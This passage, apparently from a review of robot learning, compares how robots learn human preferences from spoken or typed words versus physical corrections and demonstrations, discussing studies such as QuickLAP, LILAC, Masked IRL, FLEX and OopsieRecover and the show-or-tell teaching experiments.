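A word for force is useful only if the robot connects it with the right force. *Tabero* (2026) tested this connection in a robot policy that uses vision, touch and language. The policy had learned from examples labelled with some adverbs, and the researchers then tried two that it hadn't seen:

| Adverb in the instruction | Average grip force | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
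| "firmly" or "tightly" | 32.4 newtons | 86% |
| "gently" or "softly" | 3.7 newtons | 52% |
| "forcefully" (new) | 18.1 newtons | 64% |
| "lightly" (new) | 14.5 newtons | 61% |

The policy clearly distinguished the adverbs it had learned. The paper describes the forces for new adverbs as fitting their meanings, but that seems generous. For "lightly", the robot gripped with almost four times as much force as for "gently", and only a fifth less than for "forcefully".

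Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, studied the styles that fall between the labels. Their system first learns a scale without using words. A neural network reduces each example motion to a single number $z$, and training keeps the following error small for every pair of motions:

$$\big(|z_i-z_j|-\beta\,d(\xi_i,\xi_j)\big)^2$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the two motions and $\beta$ is a scaling factor, not the measure of a person's reliability. A motion halfway between the gentlest and the firmest should therefore fall about halfway along the scale. When a user makes a request, a language model uses it, the current position on the scale and descriptions of the two ends to pick a new position. The robot's policy acts on that number without receiving the request itself.

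The researchers tried this on two tasks. A simulated arm wiped a table with a cloth after training on 30 demonstrations at five heights, where a lower height meant more pressure. A real arm folded a T-shirt with a human partner after training on 15 demonstrations at three degrees of tightness. For comparison, they trained policies that took the words as a direct input, with labels for all or only some of the styles in the data. They tested seven wiping styles and five folding styles, some of which fell between the training examples.

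Policies that used the words directly and had labels for every style came about as close to the target as the new system. When they had labels for only the two extremes, like the new system, they performed worst on both tasks. The proportional scale made little difference to wiping but substantially improved folding, where the styles differ in more complicated ways.

Relative requests caused the most difficulty. Starting from the tightest fold, the researchers asked five times for a fold "a bit more loosely than before". The new system loosened the fold each time. The best policy that used words directly soon settled on one tightness, even when its prompt described the previous fold. It reached about the same tightness when asked for tighter folds. Its language encoder had given the opposite requests similar representations, perhaps because the sentences differ by only one word.

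The prompts in these tests came from a second language model that had extra information about the task, so they were probably more regular than real people's requests. Robledo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a user study. They also supplied part of the grounding themselves by telling the first language model that styles vary linearly along the scale and that "slightly more" means moving by about 10 to 20 per cent of the range. On the massage scale, that would be 1 to 2 newtons, which is too much for a client who wants 0.3 more.

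Even so, the results suggest that when words seem imprecise, the problem is often how the robot grounds them, not the language. If words are merely too coarse to describe a preference, a scale and the chance to say "a bit more" may be enough. By contrast, *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication* (2025) argues that gentleness of touch is hard to describe and that people would rather demonstrate it, as when a therapist explains an exercise and then gently turns the patient's leg. To connect language with force, the researchers had ten people describe forces in words and produce forces to match words.

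### People teaching people

Because robots have difficulty with words, experiments with human learners give a clearer test of what language itself can convey. In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), 416 people played an online game in pairs. The learner had eight seconds to steer a figure around a screen, collecting coloured shapes worth either +1 or −1 point. Only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either typed messages to the learner or replayed the level while the learner watched. Both kinds of teaching came at the same point in the game, so timing did not affect the comparison.

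The objects varied in colour, shape and whether they were filled or hollow, which made eight kinds. Under the simplest rule, one feature determined an object's value, so all triangles might be good and all squares bad. A harder rule combined two features, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and a third rule was harder still. At the end, learners said what each kind was worth.

Learners who received messages got more answers right than learners who watched demonstrations (p < 0.0001). Both groups did worse as the rule became more complex, but accuracy fell more steeply in the demonstration group (p < 0.001). Learners in that group also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045). For example, someone who sees their teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that triangles are good and everything else is bad.

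Sumers and colleagues thought that language did better because teachers can use it to name the features that matter. A demonstration involves particular objects, and the learner has to work out which of their features the teacher had in mind. To test this explanation, they ran a second experiment with 568 people, in which some teachers could see which objects were good but not the colours, shapes and fillings that the learner saw.

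As predicted, being unable to name features harmed typed teaching much more than demonstrations (p < 0.001). Teachers who typed wrote things like "first 3 positive", and even with the simplest rule, their learners scored lower over the whole game than learners who watched demonstrations. Conveying the information in words was possible but very laborious. One teacher did it by typing out the value of every object in every round.

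Teachers could demonstrate a rule without knowing what the learner could see. Most of them just played well, and 75 per cent of demonstrations earned the highest possible score. Teachers found the harder of the experiment's two rules easy to demonstrate, but learners found it difficult to learn from the demonstrations. Showing someone a rule moves much of the work from the teacher to the learner, and a robot may be less able than a person to do that work.

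An earlier version of the game had already exposed the weakness of language. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, gave objects values from −10 to 10 according to their colour and shape, and compared the final scores of 164 pairs:

| How the teacher taught | Average score when the teacher saw colours and shapes | Average score when the teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | 100 | 59 |
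| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see what the learner saw didn't help on average. Demonstrations worked about as well as before.

The learners' choices also suggest that the two methods taught them different things. Pink circles were the most valuable objects for half the players, but only learners whose teachers could see the features and write about them gave this combination its proper weight. Learners who watched demonstrations were better at learning that circles in general were good, but missed how much more some were worth than others. Sumers and colleagues conclude that demonstration is robust but unspecific, and that language is more precise when it works. The drawback of this precision was that many teachers wrote about the best objects immediately and mentioned only later, if at all, that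 triangles were worthless.

These experiments hid features from the teacher, but with robots, the learner often lacks them. For example, a robot arm may have no feature for distance from people, and showing doesn't help in that case. The teachers in the game also performed the whole task, whereas a person who pushes a robot changes what it is already doing.

The content of the lessons also favoured words, because colours and shapes have common names and the rules for combining them are easy to write down. Sumers and colleagues warn that the balance may differ for physical skills, noting that people still teach music, dance, cooking and sports by demonstration even though these activities have large specialised vocabularies.

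Language may also have succeeded because the players already shared a huge vocabulary. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed this advantage by training pairs of neural networks that had to develop their own code. The teacher network could send either a string of up to ten arbitrary symbols or two demonstrations. More demonstrations hadn't helped much in an earlier test.

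With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better than symbols in situations the networks hadn't met in training. As the numbers of colours and shapes rose towards six, symbols worked better. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of facts to convey. Each demonstration is a choice among three objects, so going from three colours and shapes to six raises the number of possible demonstrations from 84 to 7,140, but the number of facts like "red is good" only from 6 to 12. Language may therefore suit complex rules even without a ready-made vocabulary, although the result comes from small networks playing one game.

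### Which features matter, and how much

If language is good at naming features, a robot could learn which features matter from words and how much each one counts from movements. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* proposes this approach. When a person types a correction, a language model edits the robot's list of features. It can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too narrow (such as from laptops to all electronics) or remove one that doesn't matter. The robot then estimates each feature's weight from demonstrations.

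The researchers tested the method in seven grid-world scenarios that needed different combinations of these edits. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 0 is the worst possible behaviour and 1 is the best. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the robot needed only that, but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden a feature. Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated the researchers' method better at understanding their intent than two alternatives. But the alternatives also used typed corrections, so the study supports the three kinds of edit but doesn't test whether words convey features better than pushes do. The researchers also chose the preferences and showed participants the path to aim for.

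In practice, people don't separate features from weights. "Stay even further away from the laptop" names a feature and indicates that its weight is too low, but the system uses only the feature. It also relies on the language model's common sense to decide how broadly a correction should apply. That works for widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but the researchers say it fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. They also suspect that language may not be enough to specify the features of fast movements or soft objects.

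### Spoken corrections to a joystick

Words can also change how a robot responds to a person's hand. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) presents LILAC, a system for people who control a robot arm with a two-axis joystick. The user first names a task, such as putting a book on a shelf, and the system works out which movements the joystick should control. If the book arrives at the wrong angle, the user can say "tilt down a little bit", and pushing the joystick left will then tilt the gripper.

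The arm's movement at each moment is

$$a=Bz$$

where $z$ contains the two joystick readings and $a$ contains six numbers, three for the gripper's change in position and three for its rotation. The matrix $B$ has a column for each joystick axis, which specifies the movement that the axis produces. The words and the situation determine $B$, and the hand supplies $z$. The user asks for a tilt in words but decides with the joystick how much "a little bit" is.

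Some phrases, such as "to the left", mean the same thing wherever the objects are, while the meaning of "towards the blue marker" depends on the scene. A language model sorts phrases into these two groups, so the system doesn't need to learn "to the left" separately for each arrangement of objects. Training used 50 demonstrations of whole tasks and less than two hours of recorded corrections.

Twelve university students tried LILAC on tasks such as opening a drawer by a small knob and sliding a book into a gap with a few millimetres to spare. They also tried a version of the joystick system that accepted only the first instruction, and a robot that carried out the instruction on its own. They completed more tasks with LILAC than with either alternative (p < 0.05) and preferred it on six of seven measures.

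That is good evidence that people benefit from being able to speak during the motion, but not that speaking is better than pushing, because nobody could push the arm. Some participants also gave spoken corrections for most of the task and moved the arm along one axis at a time, using speech much as other joystick users use a button to switch control modes.

"Rotate" and "tilt" caused trouble because some people meant them from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's. If the two face each other, clockwise for one is anticlockwise for the other. When both meanings are equally likely, the word doesn't indicate a direction. Someone who turns the gripper by hand doesn't have to choose a viewpoint. LILAC also interpreted each phrase without using earlier ones, so it couldn't follow "no, the other way". A better system could remember earlier phrases, but it would still need to find out whose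 viewpoint the user meant.

### Matching the channel to the content

Words work better than physical corrections for conveying a rule that covers many objects, has exceptions or depends on something other than the robot's movement. The teaching experiments are fairly strong evidence for this when both parties can perceive the features involved. Words are also better for telling a robot what to ignore or why something matters. The person who moved their grandmother's cup could explain why in one sentence, though the robot would still need some way to represent that reason.

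Touch works better than words for conveying amounts that people can feel but not name, and directions that the person and the robot might describe differently. The evidence about amounts is weaker, because the calculation in bits depends on how accurately people push, and Robledo and colleagues' results suggest that repeated requests for "a bit more" could close much of the gap. None of these experiments had people convey the same force both by pushing and by speaking, with equal time for each.

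Many everyday preferences have one part that is easy to say and another that is easier to show. "Keep hot drinks this far from electronics" needs words for the drinks and the electronics, and a gesture or movement for "this far". Ngui and colleagues suggest one way to get the distance. If a person moves an object only until the robot's motion becomes acceptable, the place where they stop indicates how much the preference matters to them.

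If people generally pick the channel that suits what they want to convey, their choice of channel is informative too. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between types of feedback the meta-choice, and apply the same formula to it. A person standing beside the robot who says "not over the laptop" could have pushed the arm aside, so they may have a general rule in mind. But the robot has to know which channels were available, because someone holding a baby will speak and someone who can't speak will push, whatever their preference is.

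## Interpreting words and corrections together

A driver in a semi-autonomous car nudges the steering wheel as the car nears a traffic cone. The nudge moves the car away from the cone, but also off the centre of its lane and closer to a puddle, so the driver may have wanted any of the three. Shouting "Stay away!" would also be ambiguous by itself, because it doesn't specify what to stay away from, or by how much. Together, the two signals are much clearer, because the cone is the only object the nudge moved the car away from.

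*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for cases like this. It uses words to change what the car learns from the driver's physical corrections, whereas LILAC used them to change what a joystick does.

### Merging a sentence with a nudge

The car's reward function is a weighted sum of up to six features: distance from cones, distance from puddles, distance from other cars, position in the lane, staying on the road, and speed. After a nudge, the car calculates how much each feature changed. The physical-only update would then change each weight in proportion to the change in its feature, so the car would learn about the cone, the lane and the puddle from a single nudge.

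QuickLAP instead sends the driver's words to a language model, along with the list of changes. The model marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant to what the driver said, and the prompt includes a warning that a feature may be irrelevant even if the nudge changed it a lot. In response to a second request, the model estimates how far and in which direction to move each weight, and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. If the driver says "Stay away!" near both a cone and another car, the model should mark both as relevant, propose small changes and give moderate confidence. If the driver says "Stay away from cones", it should propose a large change to one weight with high confidence.

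The system treats the proposed change $\mu$ as a noisy measurement of the change the driver wants. For each feature, it looks for the change in weight $d$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$d\,\Delta\Phi-\frac{\Lambda}{2}d^2-\frac{(\mu-d)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term is the evidence from the nudge, which changed the feature by $\Delta\Phi$. The second pulls the weight back towards its current value, and the prior precision $\Lambda$ sets how hard it pulls. The third pulls the weight towards the model's proposal. The language variance $\sigma^2$ is small when the model is confident, which makes this pull strong. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

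$$d=\frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta\Phi+\mu}{\Lambda\sigma^2+1}$$

For a relevant feature, $\Lambda$ is about 1. Suppose the nudge raised the cone feature by 0.2 and the model proposes raising its weight by 1.0:

| Language variance | Influence of the words | Influence of the nudge | Change in the cone's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.27 |

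In the paper's illustration of the trade-off, a confidence of 0.76 gives a variance of about 0.1, and 0.24 gives about 10. Even in the bottom row, the words produce a third of the change, because the proposed shift is five times as large as the nudge. If the driver says nothing, the variance is effectively infinite and only the nudge counts.

For an irrelevant feature, the prior precision is about a million, so its weight hardly moves. The words therefore serve the same purpose as Losey and colleagues' rule of updating one weight at a time, under which the robot had to guess the feature from the size of the change.

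The system also limits the proposed shift to five times the change that the nudge made to the same feature. This keeps the learning stable, but the car can't learn from words about any feature the nudge didn't change. For example, a driver who steers round a cone on a dry road and says "and keep out of puddles too" won't change the weight on puddles.

The update relies on the language model's stated confidence matching how often it is right, which Abi Nader and colleagues assume but haven't tested directly. The model's input also includes the effects of the nudge, so the nudge may count twice, once in its own term and once through the model's proposal.

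### Simulated drivers

The first driving tests used a simulated driver who cared most about avoiding cones and other cars. It corrected the car four times per drive and used one of six phrases, from "Be careful." to "Steer clear of the cone." To measure error, the researchers scaled the learned and true weights to the same overall length and took the average squared difference, so 0 is perfect:

| Road | Nudge only | Nudge, with words choosing the features | QuickLAP |
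|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The paper's summary reports that QuickLAP cut the error by more than 70 per cent. Compared with nudges alone, it did so on the two simpler roads, but the reduction was 23 per cent on the three-lane road and 35 per cent on the four-lane one. One might expect words to help most on those last two roads, where a nudge has the most possible meanings.

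In the middle column, the learner uses the words to select which weights to update, but not to decide how far to shift them. Averaged over the four roads, this selection accounts for a little under half of QuickLAP's improvement, and the shifts proposed from the words account for the rest. Some of the gain from the proposed shifts may come from larger updates rather than a better understanding of the driver. Words could move a weight up to five times as far as the nudge could, and the simulated driver's true weight on cones was very large. A nudge-only learner with a higher learning rate would have been a useful comparison.

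Vague wording increased the error surprisingly little. The average error was 0.28 for "Be careful" and between 0.17 and 0.21 for the other five phrases, compared with 0.51 for nudges alone.

The researchers also tested a "language only" version, which removes the nudge from the update formula. It did about as well as the full system. On the four-lane road, its error was 0.202, compared with 0.206 for the full system. In a second simulation, a robot arm carried a block past an obstacle, and the phrases included "Go left" and "AHH!" The error there was 0.043 for language only and 0.044 for the full system, compared with 0.102 for physical corrections alone.

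Even the "language only" version used the physical correction. Its prompt included how the correction had changed each feature, which is presumably how the language model made sense of "AHH!" In a test reported in the appendix, the researchers removed this information and the current weights from the prompt. The model then couldn't work out what phrases such as "Careful!" and "Stay away!" referred to, and its error was clearly higher than the full system's in both simulations. Because the researchers removed both at once, the test doesn't show how much of the extra error came from hiding the correction. The near tie in the main results therefore suggests that a language model can combine words and a correction about as well as the formula does, not that words can replace the correction.

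### Experts and ordinary drivers

Twelve expert users then tried the system on the simulated arm, pushing and twisting a device to move the gripper while they spoke. Each first saw the path they were supposed to teach and then made three rounds of corrections. Both versions that used words had lower error than physical corrections alone, and the two were again about equally accurate.

In a study, 15 non-experts aged 22 to 35 taught a simulated car using a gaming steering wheel and a microphone. Each person used all three methods, on a different road each time, after watching the driving they were meant to teach. The average error was 0.58 with steering alone, 0.57 with the "language only" version and 0.46 with the combination, which was significantly lower than with steering (p = 0.040) or words (p = 0.015) alone.

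Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the difference to how people talked. Nearly all of the simulated driver's phrases were about avoiding something, which matches a feature directly. Real drivers said things like "move to the right lane". The car has a feature for staying in the centre of a lane but none for which lane it is in, and the instruction describes a manoeuvre without giving the reason for it. When a sentence doesn't fit the features, the language model should assign it low confidence, and the full system then relies more on the steering, which the "language only" version can't do.

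This is the best evidence in the study for combining the two signals in a formula, since both versions gave the language model the same information. However, the combination's error was higher than in any of the simulated scenes. People ranked it first overall, but on a seven-point scale they gave it 3.8 for understanding them and 2.5 for ease of use, both below the midpoint. Steering alone got 2.0 on both questions. The combination was rated significantly higher than steering for understanding and collaboration, but not for ease of use or predictability. One reason may be that people had to turn the wheel to start giving any feedback, including speech.

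The system is also slow for use in a car. In the pilot, recording the speech took about a second, transcribing it took one to two, and each of the two requests to the language model took 0.4 to 1.5. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers roughly 40 to 80 metres in that time. The nudge would still steer the car round this cone, but the system might learn from it only in time for the next one. The researchers expect faster models to reduce the delay to less than a second.

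### Words that select, demonstrations that show

QuickLAP uses words to help determine both which features matter and how much. Other systems use words only to help determine which features matter. Peng, Bobu and colleagues had already pointed out in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* that even saying which features matter can be too difficult, because people may find them hard to describe or impossible to list in full.

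*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines words with whole demonstrations instead of corrections. It uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour. A robot arm hands over a mug of coffee, and 19 numbers describe each moment of the motion, including the position and rotation of the gripper and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. A neural network learns a reward from these numbers, but with few demonstrations it tends to pick up accidental patterns, such as the arm passing close to the person whenever it avoids the laptop.

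When someone says "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of the 19 numbers matter. Training then adds a penalty whenever the reward depends on one of the others:

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\,\big|$$

Here $r(s\mid\ell)$ is the reward for state $s$ given the instruction $\ell$, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with random noise added to its $j$th number. The mask $m_j$ is 1 if that number matters and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose only the laptop matters. If shifting the person's recorded position changes the reward by 0.2, the penalty grows by 0.2, and the network gradually learns to ignore where the person is.

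A simpler method, setting the irrelevant numbers to zero, worked well when the mask was perfect but poorly with the language model's masks, because a single mistake hid information the robot needed. With the penalty, the network can still use a number wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters. In simulation, a method that used the words only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well.

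Demonstrations can also complete a vague instruction. If someone says only "Stay away" while guiding the arm in a curve, a language model compares their path with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what they were avoiding. Hwang and colleagues tested this on instructions that left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The suggestions included the right instruction 76 per cent of the time. However, the test had only three possible objects, and each preference concerned just one. When training the reward, the researchers also used the most accurate of five rounds of suggestions, and a robot in use couldn't tell which round that was.

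They then tested the trained system, without further training, on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real arm. For preferences that weren't in its training data, the paths it chose fell short of the best available path by 45 per cent less than the other method's. With perfect masks, the shortfall was 59 per cent smaller, so a good part of the remaining error came from the language model misinterpreting the instruction.

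*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* separates the roles of words and motion more strictly. Its method, FLEX, uses words only to edit the list of features and sets the weights from demonstrations alone. A language model makes the edits in a fixed order. It first adds a feature, and writes the code to compute it, only if the existing features don't cover the person's complaint. It then broadens features and finally removes irrelevant ones, so a single complaint about coffee on a laptop can lead to all three edits.

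Because one edit builds on another, the researchers tested FLEX on sequences of five corrections, changing the objects on the table between corrections. The tasks were carrying coffee past electronics, a lit candle past things that burn, and a bowling ball past fragile things. FLEX usually learned the preference after one or two corrections and kept it. Methods that could only add features, or only remove them, got worse as corrections accumulated. For someone teaching a household robot for months, performance over many corrections would matter more than the result of any single one.

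However, nobody in the FLEX study gave the robot both verbal corrections and demonstrations. The 12 participants typed corrections, which the researchers paired with demonstrations recorded by experts when testing them on a real arm. It remains unclear whether one person's words and movements would fit together as well.

### Explaining a takeover

A large learned policy has no list of features to edit. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) combines words with takeovers to correct vision-language-action models. It leaves the models unchanged and adds rules for choosing among the movements they generate.

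Suppose the robot is about to knock a mug against a coffee machine. The person takes over, moves the mug clear, hands back control and says what the correction was for. The words indicate which objects matter and why. The moment of takeover marks the situation in which the correction applies, and the person's motion shows what the robot should have done. From all this, a vision-language model (which handles both images and text) writes a short program that gives each situation a cost:

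$$C=C_{\text{gate}}\,\big(C_{\text{correction}}+\lambda\,C_{\text{task}}\big)$$

The gate is 1 when the rule applies, such as when the mug is close to the machine, and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the fault, the task term rewards progress on the task, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Because the program describes objects as sets of points in space and doesn't refer to particular joint movements, it can still apply when the machine is somewhere else.

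The motion also tests the program. The gated correction cost must be higher on average just before the takeover than while the person was in control. A rule about distance from the machine would pass if the cost fell from, say, 0.6 to 0.2. If the vision-language model had instead written a rule about tilting the mug, and the mug was equally level before and after the takeover, the cost wouldn't fall and the model would have to revise the rule. A second test checks that the rule would have been triggered before the person stepped in, but this is easy to pass because the system sets the trigger level from those same moments.

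When a rule is triggered in a new scene, the robot samples several movements from its policy, predicts how the relevant points would move under each, and executes the movement with the lowest cost.

In simulation, Bahety and colleagues collected five to eight corrections for each of three kitchen tasks. A version of HG-DAgger, which retrains the policy on the corrective movements, helped when the robot started from the situations where people had corrected it, but not when the objects or the kitchen changed. The new method also worked in the changed scenes. In a separate test on placing a mug, it succeeded 84 per cent of the time after eight corrections, compared with 28 per cent for HG-DAgger after at least as many. On three tasks with a real arm, its average progress through the task was 61 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the next best method. After one correction about a coffee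 machine's steam handle, the robot avoided the handle in all ten new scenes, even though the researchers steered it towards the handle each time.

The comparison with HG-DAgger suggests that copying the motion isn't enough for new scenes. It is less clear what the motion adds to the words. One rival method generated its rules from language alone and generalised poorly, but it had only the task description. Nobody tested a version that received the person's explanation without their movements. For the steam handle, the words "avoid colliding with the steam handle" might have been enough.

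The rules also describe only where things are, so they can't represent contact force. If a massage client pushed the robot's hand away and said "not so hard," the program couldn't express that preference.

### What people show but don't mention

The four systems divide the work differently, and they also differ in what happens to a feature that nobody mentions:

| System | Taken from words | Taken from motion | A feature nobody mentions |
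|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLAP | Which features matter, and a suggested change in their weights | A second estimate of the change, and context for the words | Keeps its current weight |
| Masked IRL | Which parts of the scene matter | The reward itself, and missing parts of the instruction | The reward learns to ignore it |
| FLEX | Which features to add, broaden or remove | All the weights | May drop off the list |
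| OopsieRecover | The relevant objects and the reason for the correction | When the rule applies, and a test of the rule | Stays with the original policy |

The last column matters most for preferences that are hard to put into words. Suppose someone guides the arm round a laptop, says "Stay away from the laptop", and keeps the mug level without thinking about it. The demonstration contains the preference for a level mug, but if the language model marks only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant, Masked IRL discourages the reward from depending on the mug's angle. The instruction therefore makes the robot less likely to learn a preference the person showed it. QuickLAP wouldn't learn the preference from that correction either, but it would keep whatever it had already learned about tilt.

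Assuming that people don't care about features they leave out of their instructions is reasonable when demonstrations contain many accidental details, and the reduced need for data suggests that it usually helps. In the simulated tests of Masked IRL, however, the instructions came from the same list of features as the true preferences. The simulated people had no preferences that they showed but couldn't name, so the tests couldn't reveal the harm of ignoring such preferences.

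### When speech and action disagree

One driver in the QuickLAP study told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. An update based only on the steering would have taught the car to approach obstacles. According to the paper, combining the steering with the driver's words avoided this by balancing the two signals.

Under the update formula, a clear sentence easily outweighs a mistaken correction, but a vague one may not. Suppose the mistaken steering lowers the cone feature by 0.2, while the language model proposes raising its weight by 1.0. With a language variance of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.89. With a variance of 10, it falls by 0.09, a small change in the wrong direction. The two signals cancel at a variance of 5, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.31 in the paper's illustration.

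This works as long as the mistake is in the steering. If the driver steers correctly but says "left" for "right", a confident language model could outweigh the steering. The model may detect the error, because its input includes the effect of the nudge. When another participant's "cone" came out as "coin", the system identified the intended word because the scene contained a cone and no coin. But the formula doesn't check whether the two signals agree. It produces a compromise between them, which is worse than the correct signal alone when the other is a mistake. Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how well the system handles contradictory input, so the evidence comes mostly from one driver's mistake.

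In the other systems, motion usually overrides words. FLEX ignores what words imply about weights, so if someone says "keep away from the laptop" and the demonstrations go close to it, the robot will learn that laptops matter and that it should approach them. OopsieRecover rejects a rule that the person's movements don't support and prompts the vision-language model for another. This protects the robot from a badly worded explanation, but a clumsy takeover could make the system reject a good rule. If it runs out of attempts, it keeps the last rule even though that rule failed the tests.

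None of the four systems asks the person which signal they meant. A robot arm holding a mug usually has time to ask, although a car beside a cone does not.

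## Whether instructions in language alone are enough

A robot that runs on a vision-language-action model often gets only a sentence from the person it works for. The argument that a sentence isn't enough has three premises:

1. Some of people's preferences are finer than anything they can say, or different from what they do say.
2. People can convey these preferences to a machine by correcting it.
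3. No exchange of words that people would have the patience for would convey them as well.

If all of this is true, a machine that takes instructions only in words will miss part of what people want, however well it understands the words. But the argument requires that the preferences people can't describe are also ones they can teach by pushing a robot, and there is little evidence for this. Psychologists have mostly used jams, posters and faces to study what people can't describe, while roboticists have used cups, laptops and coloured shapes to study what people can teach by pushing.

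### Gaps between wanting and saying

People rarely know quantities such as the force of a thumb, so it is easy to think of preferences they can't put into words precisely. In the poster experiment, the women who wrote down their reasons were less happy with their choice weeks later, which is some evidence that what people say can also differ from what they want.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that assistants should learn from people's edits because users may not list, or even be aware of, all their preferences, and may find them hard to describe. They assume this and don't measure how often it happens.

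The indirect instructions that drivers gave in the study by Abi Nader and colleagues, such as "move to the right lane", may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the drivers had just watched the driving they were supposed to teach and could have described what it avoided. Expert users did about as well when the update formula used only their words, so the drivers may have needed practice in talking to the system more than a richer language.

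The main evidence against the premise that some preferences are hard to put into words comes from Morris and colleagues, who found that people can report fairly accurately how much weight they give to each attribute on a list. But a weight measures only relative importance, so someone can know that pressure matters to them more than rhythm without knowing how many newtons they like.

### Targets that one sentence could state

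People can certainly teach robots by correcting them. In the main user studies, though, the experimenters chose what participants had to teach:

| Study | What participants had to convey | Words that would convey it |
|---|---|---|
| Losey and colleagues, first study | An upright cup, a lower cup, or a path round a laptop | "Keep the cup upright", "Carry it lower" or "Go round the laptop" |
| Wang and colleagues | Which hole each shape belonged in | "Put each shape in the hole of the same colour" |
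| Abi Nader and colleagues, driving study | Driving they had just watched | "Stay well away from the cones" |
| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | Preferences such as avoiding electronics with coffee | "Keep coffee away from electronics" |

The instruction "Carry it lower" doesn't specify how much lower, but the experimenters knew the exact path and could have given the height. Their experiments therefore show that physical corrections can convey a preference, but don't show that verbal instructions would have failed.

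Wang and colleagues gave participants unusual freedom to interrupt the robot whenever and however they saw fit, but not to choose what to aim for. Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a single best behaviour. They consider this assumption realistic for driving, where people mostly follow the same rules, but less so for assistive robots or factory work, where people's goals differ.

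A fairer test would let people pursue their own preferences both by talking to a robot and by pushing it. No published experiment seems to do this. The five students who trained Baxter could stop whenever they were satisfied, but they couldn't give it spoken instructions. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed four kinds of signal for a robot that then fetched objects for them during a word puzzle, and all of them created signals they liked. These preferences were real and probably hard to describe, but the participants weren't correcting a motion, and the study didn't compare designing a signal with describing one.

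When there is no known target to measure success against, an experimenter could have each person teach one robot by talking and another by pushing, for the same number of minutes. Each person would later choose between the two motions without knowing which was which. If most people chose the motion they had taught by pushing, that would be direct evidence that words had missed something. If they split evenly, words would probably be enough for that task.

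### What a longer conversation could add

A single sentence given before the task starts is the weakest form of instruction in language. People can also give numbers, ask for "a bit less" while the robot is moving, and answer its questions.

If a massage robot announces that it is pressing with 4 newtons, the client can gradually learn what 4 newtons feels like, much as cooks learn what different oven temperatures do. After a few sessions, a client who couldn't name a force at first may be able to ask for 4.2 newtons. This works for preferences that come up repeatedly, but is of little use to someone who uses the robot only once.

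Comparisons such as "softer" don't require the client to give a number, and four of them can pick out one of sixteen levels of pressure. More features require more comparisons, though. If a massage stroke has five features with sixteen levels each (force, angle, speed, contact area and length), the client needs to make up to twenty comparisons. They can instead adjust all five features in one movement by taking hold of the robot's hand, but the movement may also change features they didn't mean to change.

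A client who uses comparisons also has to know which feature is wrong. If the thumb hurts because of its angle, asking for "softer" will produce a weak massage at the same bad angle. A robot could help by asking good questions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names a feature it doesn't understand and people give a demonstration that focuses on it. The study collected 216 demonstrations under three feedback conditions. People appeared to follow the instruction to focus on the named feature, but were less careful about the others. The researchers suggest showing people the intended behaviour along with the feature's name. Because the robot asked in words and people answered with movement, the study supports combining the two more than relying on words.

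Language models can fill in what people leave out of their instructions, so a robot that uses one needs to ask fewer questions. A robot told to fetch coffee can infer that the cup should stay upright and away from the laptop, because nearly everyone wants this. A robot giving a massage can infer a typical pressure in the same way, but not the pressure a particular client likes.

These replies help only if the person can talk while the robot acts. Someone who says "softer" as the robot's thumb presses on them is judging what they feel, just as they would be if they pushed the thumb away. The argument for physical corrections is therefore strong when the robot takes only one instruction in advance, but when people can talk to it throughout the task, the argument's strength depends on how much more time and patience talking takes than pushing.

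### Steering by meaning and steering by choice

Some researchers think that pushes and similar signals convey preferences less well than language does. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* that methods which only adjust a robot's movements can handle a narrow range of preferences. They say real steering requires "forming a semantic understanding" of what the person wants.

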